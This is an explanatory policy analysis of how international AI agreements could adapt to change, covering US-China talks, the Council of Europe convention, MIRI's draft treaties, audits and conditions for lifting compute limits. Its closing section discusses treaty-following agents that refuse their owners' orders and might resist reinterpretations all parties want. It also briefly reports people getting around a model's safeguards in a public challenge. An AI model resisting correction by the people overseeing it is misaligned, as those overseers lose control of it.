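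Inspectors would need something to measure. Limits based on what a model can do, instead of the computing that went into it, would avoid the problem of loosening thresholds. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure. An agreement based on testing would depend on tests that repeatedly need replacing.

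### Rivalry between the United States and China

AI differs least from the older subjects in the rivalry surrounding it. The Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the NPT all came out of the Cold War. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the nuclear comparison partly because hostile superpowers did build agreements they could verify. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports one reading of the history in which the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have not yet reached a similar understanding about AI.

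After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would share testing methods in a dialogue on "superintelligence" and would go on competing (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Trump and Xi then agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

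An incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The parallel is encouraging but easy to overrate, because the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis and test ban talks had already been going on for years.

If the two countries did make a binding agreement, it would look more like the ABM, INF and New START treaties, which all ended, than like the NPT.

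### Does a treaty need an agreed danger?

*Architecture Without an Architect* argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations and the United Nations followed world wars, the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the revulsion at chemical weapons owes much to their use in the First World War. Governments have no comparable shared experience of AI. In 2024 the UN estimated that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives, and that more than a hundred states had joined none.

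Governments have sometimes acted before they agreed on the danger. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, months before an international panel of scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. But those limits were affordable because chemical companies expected to sell substitutes, and the Antarctic mining ban similarly put no company out of business. Under strict limits on AI, a government that doubts the danger would have to give up income and perhaps military strength. Disagreement about the danger therefore matters most for strict limits, and much less for technical standards or an incident channel.

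### Are binding agreements out of reach for now?

*The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay written before the 2026 summits, argues that meaningful agreements are nearly impossible to reach before very powerful AI arrives. The United States can regulate its own companies and wants little from others on AI. It would distrust any process that China led, and smaller powers have no leverage over either country. Verification is becoming technically possible, but it would still require both powers to show rivals information they guard closely.

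The essay's most original argument is that a global AI treaty would be hard to negotiate while governments are still realizing what AI can do, because their priorities change when they do. The European Union's AI Act began as technical legislation on a marginal issue. When AI became politically prominent, heads of government took over, reopened earlier compromises and nearly blocked the law. A global treaty would take longer and involve more governments, so its negotiators could expect this to happen repeatedly. The essay instead predicts narrow deals after crises, and recommends drafting modest texts now that leaders can use at short notice. The Washington Naval Treaty fits this pattern, since the powers agreed only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need to win it.

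*Architecture Without an Architect* reports that governments discussing AI institutions at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 had neither the appetite nor the money for ambitious ones. It also reports that the series of AI safety summits Britain began in 2023 had turned by 2025 into an "AI Action" event that many attendees compared to a trade show.

Events in 2026 count somewhat against the sceptics. The essay described an American government with little interest in AI diplomacy, but that government has since agreed to an incident channel and a dialogue with China. However, nothing agreed so far is known to require either country to limit its AI. Sceptics could also say that the government was reacting to events, as they predicted. *Architecture Without an Architect* notes that by mid-2026, fears about the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model were already changing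 American attitudes.

Almost any deal could be called a response to some incident, so the sceptics' claim needs a stricter test. A binding agreement would be strong evidence against it if it made the United States and China give up something their developers wanted, included some means of checking, and came before AI had caused a major disaster. A published procedure for the incident channel, or a common definition of human control, would be weaker evidence. The sceptics would look right if the dialogue continued for several years, as the one among the five nuclear powers has, without producing any duty that either side could break.

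## How do proposed AI agreements plan for change?

As of December 2026, no agreement in force is known to limit how powerful an AI system a country may build. Governments have signed one AI treaty, which has not taken effect, and set up a UN forum that can only hold discussions. Researchers have gone much further, drafting whole treaties with voting rules, thresholds and exit clauses.

### What exists in December 2026

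The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties promise to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

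Article 30 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified but isn't a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including at least three by member states. At least three months must then pass, so it cannot take effect before February 2027.

The Council of Europe's AI convention will be hard to amend. The Committee of Ministers, in which only the Council's member states sit, must approve the text of an amendment, and every party must then accept it. If the United States ratified, it would have no vote on approving an amendment but could block one by not accepting it. China, which took no part in the drafting, could join only by invitation, and any existing party could prevent that. The parties will meet "whenever necessary", whereas the ITU's conferences and the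 NPT's reviews are held at regular intervals. A party can leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason.

The convention can adapt in other ways. Each party declares how it will deal with private companies and may change its declaration at any time, much as parties to the Paris Agreement set their own pledges. The EU has declared that it will use its AI Act, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". The text also has no numbers that could go out of date, and the preamble leaves room for further treaties on specific issues. But the convention excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and parties need not apply it to their national security activities. It therefore leaves out much of what a treaty on the most dangerous AI would have to cover.

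The UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 to discuss cooperation and share good practice (Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 2026). A panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, prepared a preliminary report for the Dialogue (United Nations).

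The UN's AI panel resembles the expert panels that serve the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Under Article 6, the parties to the protocol reassess their limits at least every four years using these panels' reports, and they can then adjust the limits by vote. The UN's AI panel can update its findings just as easily, but there are no limits for governments to adjust in response.

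The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have an incident channel and a dialogue on AI. Neither is known to have a binding rule for how it can be changed, so in practice the two governments can expand or drop them at will. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was pessimistic in July, before the two countries' autumn summits.

### Two drafts of a ban on superintelligence

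The most detailed rules for change come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. MIRI's draft agreement has two versions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* ("the two-power draft") puts the United States and China in charge. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* ("the book draft") accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and shares power more widely.

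Both versions ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and may use no more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that has already been released, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover new runs of that size. The drafters call these numbers guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

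Both drafts also ban research into better training methods. If the ban worked, the thresholds would loosen much more slowly than the tenfold a year that Epoch AI estimates for recent progress. The drafters expect some progress to continue anyway, so a technical body would test newly trained models to check whether the thresholds still made sense.

| | Two-power draft | Book draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | The United States and China, perhaps others later | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones |
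| Emergency change to a threshold | The head of the technical body, at once, for 30 days | The same |
| Keeping the change after 30 days | Every council member must agree | A majority of the council members voting |
| Amending the main text | The council members agree; other parties have no vote | Every party must accept, but if the council recommends the change, 90 days' silence counts as acceptance |
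| Review conference | Every three years | The same |
| Duration and exit | Unlimited; 12 months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | The same |

Several of these rules have good precedents. The withdrawal wording comes from arms control treaties, and the review conferences come from the NPT, with a shorter interval because AI changes quickly. The Montreal Protocol also lets a majority impose a tighter limit, though its parties have never used that power. The book draft's 90-day rule resembles one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention applies its rule only to technical changes. If a state objects, the convention leaves the decision to the conference of its parties, whereas under the book draft an objection defeats the amendment.

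Other proposed rules have no precedent in the older regimes. None of those regimes lets an official change a binding limit alone, even for 30 days, or lets two states rewrite the treaty for all the others. The Partial Test Ban Treaty gives three states a veto over amendments, but a majority of the parties must also agree. Smaller countries might accept the two-power draft to get access to AI chips, which it denies to outsiders, but their duties could then change without their vote.

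Under the exit rules, a state that leaves must first hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other parties could sabotage or bomb its facilities. The drafters acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the precedents they readily found. North Korea kept its plutonium when it left the NPT, and the sanctions that followed did not make it give up its weapons. A state determined to leave an AI agreement would probably keep its chips too, unless other states could disable them.

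### A threshold that has become too loose

If, while the treaty is in force, someone finds a training method that reaches the same abilities with a tenth of the operations, the ban's threshold must drop from 10^24 to 10^23 operations to stay as strict.

Someone first has to notice the problem. Under both drafts, developers must hand over the code for runs above 10^22 operations, and the technical body can test the finished models. The two-power draft also limits these runs to methods on an approved list, so the new method needs approval before anyone can lawfully use it at that scale. If the method first appears in smaller runs, which nobody has to report, the problem could easily go unnoticed for months.

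| Step | Two-power draft | Book draft |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0: the technical body's head cuts the limit to 10^23 | Takes effect at once, though either power may be able to veto it | Takes effect at once; no state can stop it |
| Day 30: the council decides whether to keep the cut | The United States or China can end it alone | Up to 24 hours of talks to seek consensus, then a majority vote |
| If the council refuses | The limit returns to 10^24, but either power's inspectors can still refuse any run above 10^22 | The limit returns to 10^24, but the agency can still pause worrying runs |

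The two-power draft creates uncertainty on day 0 because one clause gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, while another allows emergency changes to stand for 30 days. It is also unclear whether the head of the body could issue the same cut again on day 31.

The legal delay is much shorter than in older treaties. A Montreal adjustment takes about eight months to bind the parties, while here the cut to the threshold applies immediately. Even if the decision took the full 30 days, methods improving tenfold a year would make the threshold only about 1.2 times looser in that time. The remaining delays come from the time it takes to notice the problem and from governments that don't want the change.

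In the two-power draft, the government whose companies have the better methods is more likely to veto a cut to the threshold, because a loose threshold helps those companies most. The inspectors' power partly offsets this, since every run above 10^22 needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If either government vetoed a lower threshold, the other's inspectors could refuse to approve its runs. A deadlock over the threshold would then tend to stop large training runs. It could also tempt each government to block its rival's harmless projects, and the treaty might not survive that for long.

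In the book draft, a single state can't block the cut. Eight votes are enough if all 15 members attend, and six could be enough with the minimum quorum of ten. The ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones, including the United States and China. The IAEA's Board of Governors works in a similar way when it finds a state in breach, and in 2025 a majority outvoted Russia and China on Iran. But a vote limiting what American companies may build would hurt the United States far more than the Iran vote hurt Russia. Powerful states have usually accepted majority rules only with special protection, and the book draft gives them seats on the council but no veto. A government that expected to lose such votes could refuse to join.

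Neither voting rule solves the problem that better methods would let small, unmonitored clusters do more. Under both drafts, people may own up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips without monitoring. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform 10^22 operations, the reporting line, in about a week. The ban starts at 100 times that line. If methods improved tenfold a year, then two years later a week's work on such a cluster would match what a run at the banned level could do when the treaty began. Lowering the limits on training would not help unless the council also lowered the limit on unmonitored clusters. The emergency power covers cluster size too, but each cut would bring more ordinary owners under inspection. In the long run, the drafts depend at least as much on the ban on research as on their procedures for changing these limits.

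### Audits instead of a ban

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent proposals and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. If methods improve tenfold a year, that range equals four years of progress. The proposals agree more on the need to revise thresholds. One would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold. The researchers Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. At that rate of improvement, a threshold becomes ten times looser between yearly reviews but only about 1.5 times looser between reviews two months apart.

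Scholefield and colleagues cite three domestic measures in which lawmakers or a president left such revisions to an agency: the EU's AI Act, an executive order by President Biden and a California bill. Only the EU's act is in force, since President Trump revoked the order and California's governor vetoed the bill. All three involve one government changing its own rules, which is much easier than changing a rule that rival states share.

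One proposal is a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would need audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The threshold would decide only which developers need an audit, so governments could set it low without blocking harmless models. As in MIRI's drafts, a developer using better methods could still stay below the threshold.

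The Chemical Weapons Convention is a strong precedent for using a list or number to trigger inspections. None of the older regimes gives an international network the power to order a company to stop. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council, and the ITU's Radio Regulations Board can call on a state to end interference, but neither can shut anything down.

The treaty would also depend on the quality of the audits. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI institute does not believe current tests can certify a model as safe. They also cite a researcher named Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge, such as biology questions, is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would convince policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether AI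 helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Such a trial would take time, and developers might release newer models before it finished.

The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have examined a framework convention on AI, which would leave specific duties to later protocols, as an alternative to piecemeal agreements. This design has more precedents than any other, but their results have varied widely. Two years after the ozone convention of 1985, states agreed to limit ozone-depleting chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but Kyoto took effect only in 2005 and lost support.

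A framework convention makes later additions easy to attach, but states still have to agree on them. The Council of Europe's convention is a framework convention, and more than two years after it opened for signature, one signatory had ratified it. Another proposal in the review, a framework convention by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would sort AI projects by "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. Better training methods can't weaken these terms, but governments could interpret them in opposite ways.

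### When should the limits end?

The two MIRI drafts have no end date, although the ban is meant to last only until superintelligence can be developed safely. Finke asks how the parties would know that this time had come. Raising a compute cap far enough is the same as ending the agreement, so Finke looks for conditions under which the parties should raise the cap in steps. Finke assumes that no signatory can remotely switch off another's chips and that states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

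Finke judges seven kinds of condition by four criteria, listed here from most to least weight. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when companies or governments try to game it. Sovereignty is how far a state keeps control of its own policy. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before.

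| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit stays unless all parties consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal by a state after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
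| Enough progress in preparing for AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The ratings are one author's judgment, and in the text Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low, not medium. Preparedness is the only condition rated high for accuracy. It covers safety research, protection against misuse and plans for effects such as mass unemployment. It is hard to decide when there is enough of it. A council of experts could decide, but a government that worried more about unemployment than the experts do, or less about extinction, would resent their deciding for it.

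A narrower test could be easier to agree on but may give false reassurance. Finke describes one in which paid attackers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None got harmful answers to all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days.

A record free of incidents would be simpler to check, since researchers already count them. One database that Finke cites lists 370 incidents for 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and a quiet period under the limits would reveal little about what would happen without them. A global project would let developers balance speed and safety without racing one another. However, if lifting the limits required a particular country to join the project, that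 country could keep them in place by staying out.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

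The fixed term with one extension follows New START, which is a discouraging precedent. In Finke's version, too, a party that wanted to end the cap might only have to refuse an extension. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties decide whether to extend, which would be closer to the NPT's extension by majority in 1995.

Finke borrows the idea of writing conditions later from the ozone convention, which began with research and left limits for later. Finke puts the limits first, however, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The voluntary pause on Antarctic mining is a partial precedent for this order. It held until a ban replaced it, but nobody was ready to mine.

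The ban on commercial whaling is a less encouraging precedent. The whaling commission promised to consider new limits by 1990, but members still disagree about whether the conditions for lifting the ban have been met, and Japan left over the dispute. When members haven't agreed on a test for ending a temporary limit, some may come to treat it as permanent and others may leave.

Finke also says much more about raising the cap than about lowering it. If methods improved tenfold a year, an unchanged cap would be 100,000 times looser after five years. At twofold a year, it would be 32 times looser. The new organisation might still be writing conditions for relaxing a limit that better methods had already made meaningless. Finke accepts that a cap on computing power would not stop progress, but the recommended agreement has no procedure for tightening it. The MIRI drafts have one, and Finke has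 a plan for ending the limits, so a treaty would probably need parts of both.

### Agreeing on a goal before the rules

Governments could also agree on a shared goal first and work out the rules later. The best precedent is in space law, where a 1963 declaration set out principles that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty made binding. The ozone convention is another precedent.

A goal is most useful for updating rules when people can measure progress towards it. Scientists could measure the ozone layer, so governments could see that the first CFC limits were too weak and tighten them. The NPT's disarmament clause has no agreed measure of progress, and the parties have quarrelled about the clause for more than 50 years. "AI under human control" is more like disarmament than protecting the ozone layer, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

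The commentary in the book draft argues that governments could agree to stop a race they all consider dangerous without sharing a vision of how AI should eventually develop, and that negotiating one first would add a difficult step. This is persuasive for a halt but less so for an agreement that has to be adjusted every few months, because parties that want different things will disagree about each adjustment. Finke similarly argues that ending the limits requires the parties to agree on why they adopted them.

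The two-power draft describes a middle course as a hypothetical path but does not recommend it. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and some information sharing, then add secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only later adopt verified limits. The agreement between Trump and Xi on human control of military decisions and the planned incident channel both resemble early steps on this path. Neither country is known to have promised notice of its training runs. Notice would be a modest next step that would give them some practice in revising a shared threshold before a ban depended on it.

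### AI agents that obey treaties

Legal scholars have also proposed building the rules into AI itself. A treaty-following AI agent would carry out its user's instructions unless they broke a particular treaty. If a government ordered such an agent to train a model above the agreed limit, the agent would refuse. If the other parties could check that a rival's agents worked this way, they would need to rely less on the rival's good faith.

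Developers could give every AI agent the new text of an agreement on the day a change took effect, but someone would have to decide which reading of it was correct. When the Reagan administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty, the American and Soviet governments drew opposite conclusions from the same words. An American agent and a Soviet one could have done so too, each following the treaty as its own government understood it. The parties would need an agreed interpreter, which most security treaties lack, or an agreed set of worked examples that they could revise. An agent that kept to the interpretation in use when it was built might also resist a new one that all the parties wanted.

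Reliability is a more basic obstacle. According to the two-power draft, current training methods cannot produce agents that reliably behave well under pressure, and in the public attack test that Finke describes, people quickly found ways around safeguards. A government with full control of its own agents could also retrain them in secret, so other states would have to inspect the model and confirm that it was the one in use, which is at least as hard as checking a training run.

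None of the older regimes offers a precedent for machines that refuse their owners' orders to uphold a treaty. The two-power text mentions simpler devices that would not have to interpret anything, such as AI chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. The parties could then enforce a lower limit by refusing to renew a licence. But any of those governments could also shut down another's data centres over an unrelated dispute, and a state would have to accept that risk when it joined.
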